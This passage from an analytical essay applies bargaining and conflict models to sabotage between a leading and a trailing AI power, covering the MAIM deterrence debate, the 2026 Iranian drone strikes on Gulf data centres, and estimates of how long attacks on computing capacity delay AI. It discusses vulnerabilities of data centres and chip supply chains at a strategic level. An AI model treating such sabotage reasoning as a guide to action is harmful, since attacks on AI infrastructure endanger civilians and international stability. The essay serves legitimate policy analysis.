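Another variation makes defence easier than attack, or the reverse. Suppose each unit of hardening offsets three units of spending on sabotage, so that the chance of success is *s*/(*s* + 3*h*). Each side then spends 3.75, sabotage would succeed one time in four, and the final payoffs are 79.25 and 13.25. The trailing power's net gain falls to 1.25, a third of what it spends, so a modest overestimate of its chances could turn the investment into a loss.

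In some models, the chance of success depends on the difference in spending rather than the ratio, so an undefended target has some chance of surviving a weak attack. If a little spending changes the odds only slightly, both sides may spend nothing, and no arms race begins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that both kinds of formula can be derived from a contest in which each side's performance depends on its arms and on luck. But they knew of no empirical estimates of any contest success function, so the figures of 73 and 17 are only illustrative.

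### Arming before bargaining

Economists have mostly studied this kind of race with armies and territory. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, considers two sides that arm first and then decide whether to fight or negotiate. Every unit spent on arms moves both the disagreement point and the Pareto frontier. Skaperdas assumes that the two sides can't make enforceable agreements about how much to arm, so they can only bargain over what is left after arming.

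Suppose they both claim a resource worth 100. If they fight, the war destroys 20 percent of it and the winner takes the rest. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total arms. If they settle, Nash's rule gives each side its expected payoff from war plus half of what the war would have destroyed. In equilibrium, each side spends 20 on arms and gets half of the resource, which leaves it with 30. They never fight, but together they spend 40 on arms. If war would destroy 60 percent instead, each would spend only 10 and be left with 40.

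More destructive wars therefore lead to less arming in Skaperdas's model. War destroys part of the prize whoever wins, so greater destruction makes victory less valuable to both sides and arms less useful as a threat. Sabotage falls mainly on the leader, so making it more destructive strengthens the threat and leads both sides to spend more. If the net harm in the running example rose from 40 to 80, each side would spend 10 on the race instead of 5.

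Skaperdas also finds that the two sides arm less if they divide the resource by a rule that gives less weight to threats.

### The paradox of power

Having fewer resources than the leader doesn't always mean a trailing state will lose a contest. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, points out that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones. He explains that the poorer side has more to gain from fighting over wealth than from producing it, so it puts a larger share of its resources into conflict.

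Garfinkel and Skaperdas work through a version in which each side divides its resources between arms and production. The two sides then contest everything they have produced, and each gets a share in proportion to its arms. If one side starts with 120 and the other with 80, both choose to spend 50 on arms, which is 42 percent of the richer side's resources and 63 percent of the poorer side's. They produce 70 and 30, and each takes half of the total, so both end with 50 even though the richer side started with one and a half times as much.

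The result depends on several conditions:

- The gap in resources can't be too wide. In this version, the poorer side needs more than a third of what the richer side has, or it runs out of resources before it can match the other's arms. The more decisive an advantage in arms is, the narrower the gap has to be, and Hirshleifer likewise finds that the richer side gains ground when conflict is decisive enough. The American lead in computing power, at least five to one, would be too wide, but a state can pay for sabotage out of its whole economy.
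- Each side must be able to seize what the other produces. In a related model by Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*, part of each side's output is secure. If half of it is, the sides that start with 120 and 80 spend 25 each on arms and end with 85 and 65. The poorer side still narrows the gap, but it no longer closes it.
- Neither side can be risk-averse, and what they contest can't be much more useful in combination with other resources. If either condition fails, greater wealth does bring more power.

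The assumption about seizing output fits sabotage poorly. Sabotage can destroy part of what the leader has, but the trailing power receives something only if the leader then agrees to hand it over.

The paradox also may not apply to states at all. Cruz and Torrens (2019), in *The paradox of power revisited*, model people who fight over resources within their own group while cooperating against other groups. In their model, the paradox holds for conflict within a group but not between groups. However, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, found support for the paradox in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people, though people in a laboratory are very different from rival governments.

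A difference in productivity can help the weaker side even more than a difference in wealth. Suppose that in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, both sides have the same resources, but one is four times as productive. The more productive side gives up four times as much output for every unit it spends on arms, so it buys half as many arms as its rival. The less productive side therefore has a two-thirds chance of winning.

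If a state behind in AI has engineers who are less productive at building frontier models, it gives up less by moving them to sabotage. This is probably the best economic argument for why such a state might specialise in sabotage, but it assumes that its engineers are as good at sabotage as the leader's are at defence. China trails in AI for hacking as well as in AI generally, and if AI does more of the work of both attack and defence, the leader's advantage in AI might extend to both.

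### When preparing for war makes war more attractive

In these examples, both sides prefer a settlement once they have armed, because war destroys part of what they want. But a settlement leaves both sides armed, and they may have to keep arming for as long as it lasts. War can end the arms race by eliminating one side, so it can be rational even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

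Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a two-period model. Suppose two sides have 100 units to divide in each period. War in the first period would eliminate the loser for good and destroy a tenth of the resource in both periods. Both sides have already armed equally for the first period, so that spending no longer affects the choice. If they settle, each gets 50 now and 50 later but has to spend 22.5 on arms in between, which leaves 77.5. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning 180, which is worth 90 on average. Settling is better only if war would destroy more than a fifth of the resource.

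Caring more about the future makes this worse. In a version by Skaperdas that goes on indefinitely, war breaks out if

*θ*/(1 − *θ*) > 2(1 − *δ*)/*δ*,

where *θ* is the fraction of the resource that survives a war and *δ* is how much a unit in the next period is worth compared with a unit now. If *δ* is 0.5, the two sides fight when war would destroy less than a third of the resource. If *δ* is 0.8, they fight when it would destroy less than two thirds. This is a worrying result for a contest over the long-term future, in which both sides might give later periods a great deal of weight.

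Skaperdas uses the end of the Second World War as a historical example. The Allies knew how weak Germany and Japan had become, so uncertainty about their strength doesn't explain why the Allies pressed on to total victory. He argues that they wanted to prevent a comeback like Germany's after the First World War, and that they were already competing with each other for postwar position. But he says he knows of no systematic studies that compare the possible causes of particular conflicts.

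In these models, a trailing state has little reason to start a war, because sabotage alone would rarely eliminate the leader. But a leader that expects to spend heavily on hardening for decades might prefer to attack before the trailing state finishes building its capacity. The half-net-harm rule leaves out this risk because it assumes that the trailing state gets to finish.

A large difference in strength can also make the stronger side want a fight, even without a long future to think about. In Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, both sides make investments before either a negotiation or a fight, and a fight requires further effort from both. Suppose they contest 100 units, and each unit of the stronger side's effort is as effective as four of the weaker side's. For one middling value of how much the early investments matter, and with equal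 costs, the model gives:

| | Negotiation | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Early investment (stronger, weaker) | 8, 8 | 5.2, 0.3 |
| Stronger side's share or chance of winning | 80% | 94% |
| Cost of fighting to each side | 0 | 5.5 |
| Final payoff (stronger, weaker) | 72, 12 | 83, almost 0 |

If the weaker side expects to negotiate, investing is worthwhile because every improvement in its fallback improves its deal. If it expects a fight, it has so little chance of winning that it hardly invests. The stronger side therefore does better if it can commit to fighting before either side invests. It would still prefer to fight with an advantage of three to one, but would rather negotiate at two to one. If the weaker side could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the stronger side would almost always prefer to fight.

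Much depends on whether the stronger side can commit so early. Once both sides have invested, each does better with a deal than a fight. Likewise, in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, both sides want to settle if they arm before choosing between war and peace. But if they can commit to war before arming, the richer side may prefer war, provided it isn't too destructive. This is because war damages what the winner seizes from the loser more than what the winner already had, so the poorer side has less to gain from winning and arms less than it would for a settlement.

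Even two equal sides could prefer war to a settlement if settling requires more arms than war does. Chang and Luo (2017) reach this result in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* by assuming that larger arsenals make war more destructive. The prospect of greater destruction discourages both sides from arming if they expect to fight, but not if they expect to settle.

In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, the poorer side always prefers peace and can sometimes secure it by giving some of its resources to the richer side before either arms. A trailing state that builds spoiler capacity hopes instead that the stronger side will transfer resources to it.

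## How much could a trailing state really set a leader back?

The running example assumed that the leader would lose 10 units to sabotage, or 44 if the trailing power built a much stronger capacity. A real government would have to estimate how much harm it could do, how likely an attack was to succeed, and what it would itself lose by attacking. There is little direct evidence on any of the three, because no state is publicly known to have crippled another's frontier AI programme. The best indirect evidence comes from a debate among security analysts that began in 2025, a quantitative model of attacks on computing power, and the 2026 Iran war, in which Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

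### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states won't let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. They expect threatened states to sabotage the rival's AI projects before that happens, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect a devastating counterattack.

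Their main worry is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own. A state that started one might turn a small lead into a huge one within months or years, and then build weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, add that promises wouldn't reassure anyone. Russia, for example, wouldn't be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. The developer might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies.

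Rivals would respond by climbing an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage, through open cyber attacks and physical attacks on AI facilities, to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this ladder clear in advance, to let rivals inspect each other's data centres, and to build the centres far from cities. They present MAIM both as a prediction and as something to encourage.

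Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than retaliating after an attack as under mutual assured destruction (MAD). In Nash's model, a state makes a threat to get a better deal and carries it out only if talks fail. MAIM overlaps with this model where Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections.

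Hendrycks and Khoja think attack is cheap compared with defence, for several reasons. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most labs have lax security. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing all of this soon would take a leader so much time and money that it would fall behind in AI.

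Others have also found American AI programmes vulnerable. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, spent a year studying data centre security and visited a site with former special forces. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they think even the most advanced sites under construction are probably vulnerable and dozens might be impossible to upgrade. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), also warns that Taiwan makes and packages most AI chips, and that bringing AI supply chains home would take years. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years. Private companies are likely to spend too little on protection, because others would bear much of the damage from a breach.

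These findings make a successful break-in quite plausible. They provide less evidence about how long the damage would last, which is the focus of much of the criticism of MAIM.

### Would sabotage stop a determined leader?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that MAIM could be as reliable as MAD. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see where it came from and almost certainly retaliate. AI progress is gradual, so a leader can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. It may also be able to hide its projects or spread them over many sites. Sabotage might also fail because the victim can rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere.

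Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong standards. MAIM doesn't require retaliation, so the ability to counterattack needn't survive a first strike. Nor does it require anyone to identify the saboteur, because a developer that expects sabotage may hold back no matter who would carry it out. As for red lines, the United States has never specified which cyber attacks on its infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and no one has taken down its power grid.

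Anonymous sabotage might slow the leader without provoking reprisals, but anonymity is less useful to a state that wants a better deal, because the leader can't make concessions to a state that won't admit it can carry out sabotage.

David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rival must believe that the deterring state has both the capability and the will to act. The threatened harm must exceed what the rival could gain, and the rival must respond to incentives.

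Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay an AI project, though he thinks MAIM's biggest problem is red lines, because no sharp line separates ordinary progress in AI from the dangerous kind. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If an attack corrupts a model during training, the developer may lose only the work done since its last good copy. In two tabletop exercises in which players act out an AI race, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly. Both slowed down, but he has yet to see a game in which sabotage, or even physical attack, stopped AI development. He admits that this evidence comes from only a handful of games.

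If sabotage only delays a project, a leader that hopes for world dominance may put up with it. Abecassis concludes that a deterring state would have to threaten things other than AI, which is much more dangerous.

A delay may still be enough for bargaining. Deterrence works only if the threat outweighs everything the leader hopes to gain, but in Nash's model any net harm improves the threatener's terms a little. So even the weaker sabotage in the running example was worth threatening, although it wouldn't have stopped the leader.

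The same distinction helps answer an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND research institute. The three argue that a credible threat might still fail to deter, because halting an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. This is a serious problem for a trailing state that demands a complete halt, but if it asks only for a modest share of the benefits, the leader is better off agreeing.

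Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful even against a leader that refuses to stop. The leader has to pay for hardening, which leaves less for research, and it reveals its intentions by rejecting talks and inspections. But by the same logic, a leader that can harden cheaply should do so, since this weakens the threat and gets the leader better terms in a deal. Under MAIM, states are asked not to harden in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A leader would need something in return for this restraint, such as greater confidence that nobody will attack.

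The RAND analysts also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warn that a state with poor intelligence about its rival's progress might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is racing for total dominance, and that any race to superintelligence carries the same danger of escalation. Their reply is stronger against the claim that MAIM creates this danger than against the claim that MAIM fails to remove it.

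### What a state can see

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains how such mistakes could happen. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to count, but they may be a poor guide to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised senior American officials and had needed far less hardware than comparable American models. Breakthroughs can also come faster than spies can report them, and from any of a dozen or more labs. Spying to monitor a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so the monitoring could cause a crisis.

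A state might therefore miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. If it has to decide while uncertain, it may attack for fear of permanent defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to notice and respond. Nobody has seen one happen, so their estimate is hard to check.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more optimistic. It also says that stability depends on each side being able to observe and sabotage the other's projects, but notes that states can deliberately improve both abilities.

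Poor information also damages bargaining. Suppose the trailing power in the running example believes the leader's fallback is 60 when it is really 80. It will then demand 22 units instead of 12. The leader will still demand 88, so the demands add up to 110 and the talks fail.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the odds of each step in the argument, using China as the example. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these imply about a 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks slow AI by six months or more. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they suggest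 that even a former critic of MAIM takes the possibility of substantial sabotage seriously.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

In February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones (Vogt and Kollars, *Data Center Warfare*, 2026). Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the strikes as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

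The strikes disrupted banking, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). Amazon advised customers to move their work to data centres outside the conflict area.

Iran then made clear that it might do more. The news agency Tasnim published the Revolutionary Guards' list of "legitimate targets", which included offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, concluded in March that the list had grown to 29 technology facilities in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates.

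On 3 April, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Revolutionary Guards published a video threatening OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. He said Iran would strike it if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination facilities.

RUSI suggests three possible motives for the March strikes, which Iran may have combined:

- Raising costs for its enemies. The strikes damaged the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, used up their air defences, and hurt American technology companies that matter to the US stock market.
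- Disrupting or learning about military computing. Iran probably didn't know whether American or Israeli forces used these sites, so it can't have been confident of this.
- Causing disruption that ordinary people and businesses would notice.

The April threat had the more specific purpose of deterring attacks on Iran's power and water supply. It resembles a threat in Nash's model because one side announced what it would do if the other didn't comply. But Iran wanted to prevent a US attack, and no one was negotiating over shares in the benefits of AI.

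### Did Iran get what it wanted?

In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that the March strikes failed. He thinks Iran wanted to make investors nervous about the Gulf, but the reasons to build there haven't changed. Gulf governments are supplying much of the money, at $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, and they can wait decades for a return. The region still has cheap energy and is close to hundreds of millions of users in South Asia and East Africa. The investment company Brookfield confirmed it would go ahead with its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar. The Emirati ambassador to Washington said his country was "doubling down" on American technology.

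Soliman adds that threats can strengthen an industry. Taiwan built the world's leading chip industry under decades of Chinese threats, and South Korea began a large industrial push after the United States announced it would withdraw some of its troops.

This is good evidence that the strikes didn't cause investors to flee, but it covers less than three months, and Gulf officials have an incentive to sound confident. Soliman himself reports that American technology companies had said little about their plans and that some were waiting to see how the war ended. He also recommends extra air defences, spare power and cooling, and sites spread over a wider area. In the bargaining model, the cost of these measures counts as harm to whoever pays it, even if construction continues. Gulf governments would probably pay much of it, so less of the harm would reach the United States.

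It is harder to tell whether the April threat worked. By 22 May, the two sides hadn't attacked each other's power plants, which is what Iran wanted. But that may be because a ceasefire had begun by 9 April, or because Iran could also have retaliated against the Gulf's energy supplies. The Stargate video may have added little to a threat that was already serious.

The war also gives some evidence of how often such attacks succeed. By 6 May, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles, of which 150 hit something, and 5,208 drones, of which 253 did. Soliman takes this as a sign that defending AI data centres is feasible. But these figures cover the whole war, and defenders may protect some sites much better than others. Hits on two data centres caused a day of disruption, so an attacker with thousands of weapons can threaten a target even if few get through.

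None of this shows that a trailing state could seriously damage American frontier AI. Iran attacked commercial cloud services within easy reach of its drones. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which also expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. Losing a few sites in the Gulf would be minor by comparison. Such losses could matter more if the leader puts more of its frontier computing abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as a way to harm rivals.

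### What makes the harm temporary

The most detailed estimate of lasting harm comes from *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, which models large attacks on either country's computing power. It combines forecasts of computing capacity with an estimate of how that capacity improves algorithms, then compares when superintelligence arrives with and without an attack. In the model, even extensive attacks delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario.

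Growth is the main reason an attack would set a leader back less than the initial loss suggests. Suppose a country has 1 unit of computing capacity and doubles it every year. An attack destroys 90 percent of it, leaving 0.1 units, but does not affect the supply of new chips. The country has 1.1 units after one year instead of 2, and 3.1 after two years instead of 4. After three years it has 7.1 instead of 8, because most of the capacity it would have had by then had not yet been built when the attack happened.

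In the model, disrupting the chip supply causes a longer delay, but mostly if it happens early, before the leader has installed the computers it needs. At that stage a government would have little proof that the leader's AI is dangerous enough to justify risking a war, and by the time it had that proof, the attack would achieve less.

In the model, the victim's government can also give nine tenths of the country's surviving computers to its leading lab, which stops serving customers and works only on AI research. This almost cancels out one of the larger attacks. After a smaller one, the lab can end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime. A blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might therefore speed up the leading American project. The blockade would also be extremely dangerous, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an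 AI race already makes a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war.

These results assume that the victim keeps building as fast as before, whatever it costs. Private investors and insurers might not want to fund or insure data centres that an enemy could destroy, and a government would have to decide whether to replace their money. The American technology companies that chose to wait and see in the Gulf showed a mild form of this caution. If funding dried up, the delay could be much longer than the model predicts.

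Know-how is harder to destroy than hardware, because thousands of researchers carry it in their heads and labs keep copies of their code and models. It can also reduce the amount of hardware a leader needs. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* explains that if a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model, half as many chips can train it. A leader that lost most of its computers might therefore still have enough to train a frontier model.

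But researchers also need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. An attack on computing power would slow the leader's further learning, even though the leader would keep what it already knows. That could still be a substantial loss for a leader that depends on rapid progress to stay ahead.

How much a delay matters also depends on the size of the lead. China is about seven months behind, so a one-year delay to the leader could in principle put it ahead. A few years' delay could be decisive for a state that wants to change who reaches superintelligence first, though it may sound modest to someone who wants to prevent superintelligence indefinitely. But a delay can change the order only if the attacker keeps progressing in the meantime.

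### What the attacker would lose

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* gives several reasons to doubt that China could keep progressing. A large attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres and chip supply would involve several dozen targets, and China is less able than the United States to project force overseas. China relies on imported American-designed chips, both legal and smuggled, so an attack on the supply chain would hurt its own programme. If the United States retaliated in kind, China might end up further behind than before. In the model, a preemptive Chinese strike would be almost infeasible.

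Retaliation could also go far beyond AI. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. It is unclear whether China's leaders would prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States hasn't settled how it would respond to less extreme attacks on its AI industry. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this a significant gap and recommends committing in advance to responses such as sanctions.

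Uncertainty about retaliation could matter as much as uncertainty about whether an attack would work. Suppose a successful attack would set the leader back 20 units and has an even chance of working, while the trailing power loses 4 units whether it works or not. The expected net harm is 0.5 × 20 − 4 = 6, so the threat is worth half that, or 3 units, before subtracting the cost of building the capacity. If retaliation raised the trailing power's loss to 12, the expected net harm would be −2, and the trailing power would do better not to make the threat. With the same retaliation, a 75 percent chance of success would raise the expected net harm to 3.

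Smaller and more covert attacks would be less risky for the attacker. A limited attack might not provoke a major war, and states already carry out cyber operations against each other all the time. But smaller, more covert attacks also seem to do less lasting damage. The cost of building sabotage capacity is hard to estimate from public sources.

### AI in attack and defence

Cyber attacks tend to become less effective with use. Once a state exploits an unknown flaw, the victim can find and repair it, and after a few serious incidents a leader would probably cut its most important computers off from outside networks. A state can avoid this by saving its best cyber weapons for a crisis, but the leader may find the flaws first.

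The leader's own AI makes that more likely. The best American models got much further than the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the government tests of simulated network attacks. The skills that help a model break into a network can also help the model's owner find weaknesses in their own systems, and they make retaliation easier. If the gap in AI hacking persists, a trailing state's cyber threat should lose value over time. But an attacker needs only one good way in, while the defender has to protect everything. The simulated attacks don't show whether this advantage outweighs the leader's better AI, because they didn't pit one country's attacking AI against another's defences.

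Stealing a model might be a better use of the same access than sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. Theft would raise China's fallback and probably provoke less retaliation than destroying something. But Delaney points out that a state with much less computing power might not be competitive even with the same models.

A big enough breakthrough could make older weapons useless too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the concern that AI could find ways to defeat America's existing deterrent faster than the United States could modify it, because changes to strategic defence systems usually take a very long time. A trailing state has even more reason to worry about this. Spoiler capacity that would work today might be worthless against a leader with superintelligence, so the trailing state would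 have to use its leverage before the leader developed it.

A trailing state might also attack early. Patell and Guest argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that the risk of extreme preventive action may rise if rivals see American AI as a severe enough threat, even if AI could never give the United States the power those rivals fear. They suggest that the United States could reduce this risk by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other states.

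### When the leader is the one to strike

In the best-known recent proposal for strikes on data centres, the leader attacks the trailing state. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, August 2026), which examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power through AGI. He wants the United States to start preparing for scenarios in which it would need extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, to stop China from reaching AGI first. He said the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

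Stokes called for preparation and did not propose an immediate attack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes the proposal as a call for drills. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that the idea was widely criticized as reckless.

In the bargaining model, a credible American threat of this kind would lower China's fallback and therefore its share. The leader also has less to fear from a long contest over computing power, since it starts with several times as much. But if a strike is meant to prevent a rival from ever catching up, the rival may doubt that any agreement would protect it. Proposals like this one may therefore give China a reason to build spoiler capacity even if it expects no better deal, because that capacity would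 make an American strike do more harm to the United States.

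## What if neither threats nor promises are binding?

Nash's model assumes that something compels each side to carry out its threat. Without that assumption, the stronger sabotage capacity in the running example loses its value. Using it if talks failed would leave the leader with 36 and the trailing power with 0, and this prospect raised the trailing power's share of the deal from 12 to 32. But once talks have failed, the trailing power would rather do nothing and keep 4, and the leader knows this. So the disagreement point returns to (80, 4), and the deal returns to 88 for the leader and 12 for the trailing power. If the trailing power has spent 8 on the capacity, it ends with 4 instead of the 12 it would have had without building it.

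The same reasoning disarms the leader. Retaliation that would cost the leader 4 is also something it would rather skip once talks have failed.

Nash also assumes that an umpire enforces the deal. Having no umpire is more dangerous, because a trailing power that expects the leader to break its word may prefer to sabotage the leader while it still can.

### Making a threat hard to take back

The American economist Thomas Schelling studied how people and states make threats believable in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Patell and Guest quote his paradox that a state's ability to constrain an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself". A state binds itself by giving up its freedom to back down, and the other side must see this in time. If the trailing power would lose more than 4 by backing down, perhaps because its government had staked its survival on a public promise, it would carry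 out the sabotage and could again ask for 32.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, discusses several such devices in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He writes about how a state could deter attacks on its own AI projects, but a state that threatens sabotage has the same problem. Leaders can make public commitments that are politically costly to abandon. They can also draw explicit red lines, though an opponent can then safely go right up to the line. Leaders tend to dislike rigid commitments, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to follow through on such threats in the past decade. Some threats are credible without such devices because carrying them out would be in the threatener's interest anyway.

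The most extreme commitment device is to automate the response. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The paper also says that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, which would help with both cooperation and coercion.

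If both sides can bind themselves, each has a reason to do it first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns of a "commitment race", in which different actors make incompatible commitments. Suppose the leader binds itself to accept no less than 88, while the trailing power binds itself to accept no less than 32 and to sabotage otherwise. The demands add up to 120, so the talks fail and the two sides end with 36 and 0. This can happen when two governments bind themselves in secret or at the same moment. Nash's model avoids it because each side learns the other's threat before making its demand.

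### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling also described a threat that needs less commitment, which he called a threat that leaves something to chance. A state that would never deliberately start a disaster can still start a crisis that might get out of hand. Neither side then fully controls what happens, so the threat can work even if nobody believes the state would choose the disaster.

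Suppose the leader offers the trailing power 12 and the trailing power demands 20. Either side would lose 8 by giving in. If the crisis escalated to sabotage, the leader would get 36 and the trailing power 0. The leader would then be 52 worse off than if its offer had been accepted (88 − 36), so it should give in if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 15 percent (8 ÷ 52). The trailing power would lose only the 20 it is demanding, so it can tolerate a risk of up to 40 percent (8 ÷ 20). The leader is therefore likely to give in first.

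This advantage disappears at Nash's solution. If the leader already offered 32 and the trailing power held out for 40, the leader could tolerate a 25 percent risk and the trailing power only 20 percent. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed comparing risks this way in 1930, and John Harsanyi later showed that the method leads to the deal with the largest product of gains.

So a trailing power might get its 32 without a binding threat, but only by running a real risk of disaster, which could be much worse than sabotage. If a crisis could end in a war that left both sides at −100, the leader in the first example would tolerate about a 4 percent risk of war and the trailing power about 7 percent. The trailing power would still have an advantage, but few governments could control a crisis that precisely.

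In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares such a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. He writes that conflicts between major powers used to resemble wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Nuclear powers instead bid by accepting risk, and the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent. This favours a trailing power that is defending its survival, but one that only wants a larger share of the gains from AI may care no more about that share than the leader does.

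### Threats that last as long as the talks

In Nash's model, if talks fail, they end for good. Real negotiations can continue while the two sides hurt each other, as in a strike. In *Strategic Bargaining in the Variable Threat Game* (1997), Harold Houba and Wilko Bolt put Nash's threats into a negotiation like this, with the two sides taking turns making offers. If each side fixes its threat in advance and must act on it after every refusal, the shares approach those in Nash's model as the time between offers shrinks. If neither side is bound, each threat has to be worth carrying out when the time comes, given how the other side will respond later.

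Suppose the numbers in the running example are yearly payoffs, and the harm from sabotage stops when the trailing power stops. If nobody expects sabotage to affect later talks, it lowers the trailing power's payoff by 4 a year and brings no gain, so the trailing power refrains and gets 12. But if both sides expect that one missed year would expose the threat as a bluff and fix the terms at 12 for good, the trailing power has a reason to give up 4 this year to protect a gain of 20 in each later year. Both patterns are equilibria if the two sides are patient. Without commitment, the trailing power could get anything from 12 to 32 or more, depending on what the two sides expect of each other.

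Dilip Abreu and David Pearce narrow this down in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (2007) by adding a small chance that either side is stubborn and will never change its demand or its behaviour. A rational side can then gain by pretending to be stubborn, so each tries to outlast the other. Suppose the trailing power demands 32 and keeps up its sabotage, while the leader offers 12. Each year they hold out, the leader loses 32, because it gets 36 instead of the 68 it would have if it gave in. The trailing power loses 12. Both are holding out for the same extra 20 a year, but the leader loses more by waiting, so it gives in almost at once.

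Abreu and Pearce show that, as the chance of stubbornness shrinks towards zero, a side can secure nearly its share under Nash's variable-threat model by demanding that share and using Nash's threat while it waits. Their 2015 paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining with Endogenous Threats*, also treats the threats as part of a repeated game. Enforcing threats is less of a problem there than in Nash's original model, because each side acts on its threat to influence a deal that is still possible.

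This result is the best theoretical reason to think that spoiler capacity could benefit the trailing power without an umpire to enforce threats. But it requires harm that the trailing power can keep inflicting and then stop. A cyber weapon that works only once fits badly, because the leader then repairs the weakness and the trailing power has nothing left to offer in return for a deal. The two sides also need time for many rounds of bargaining, and Abreu and Pearce still assume that they can sign an enforceable contract at the end.

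### When the leader can take everything back

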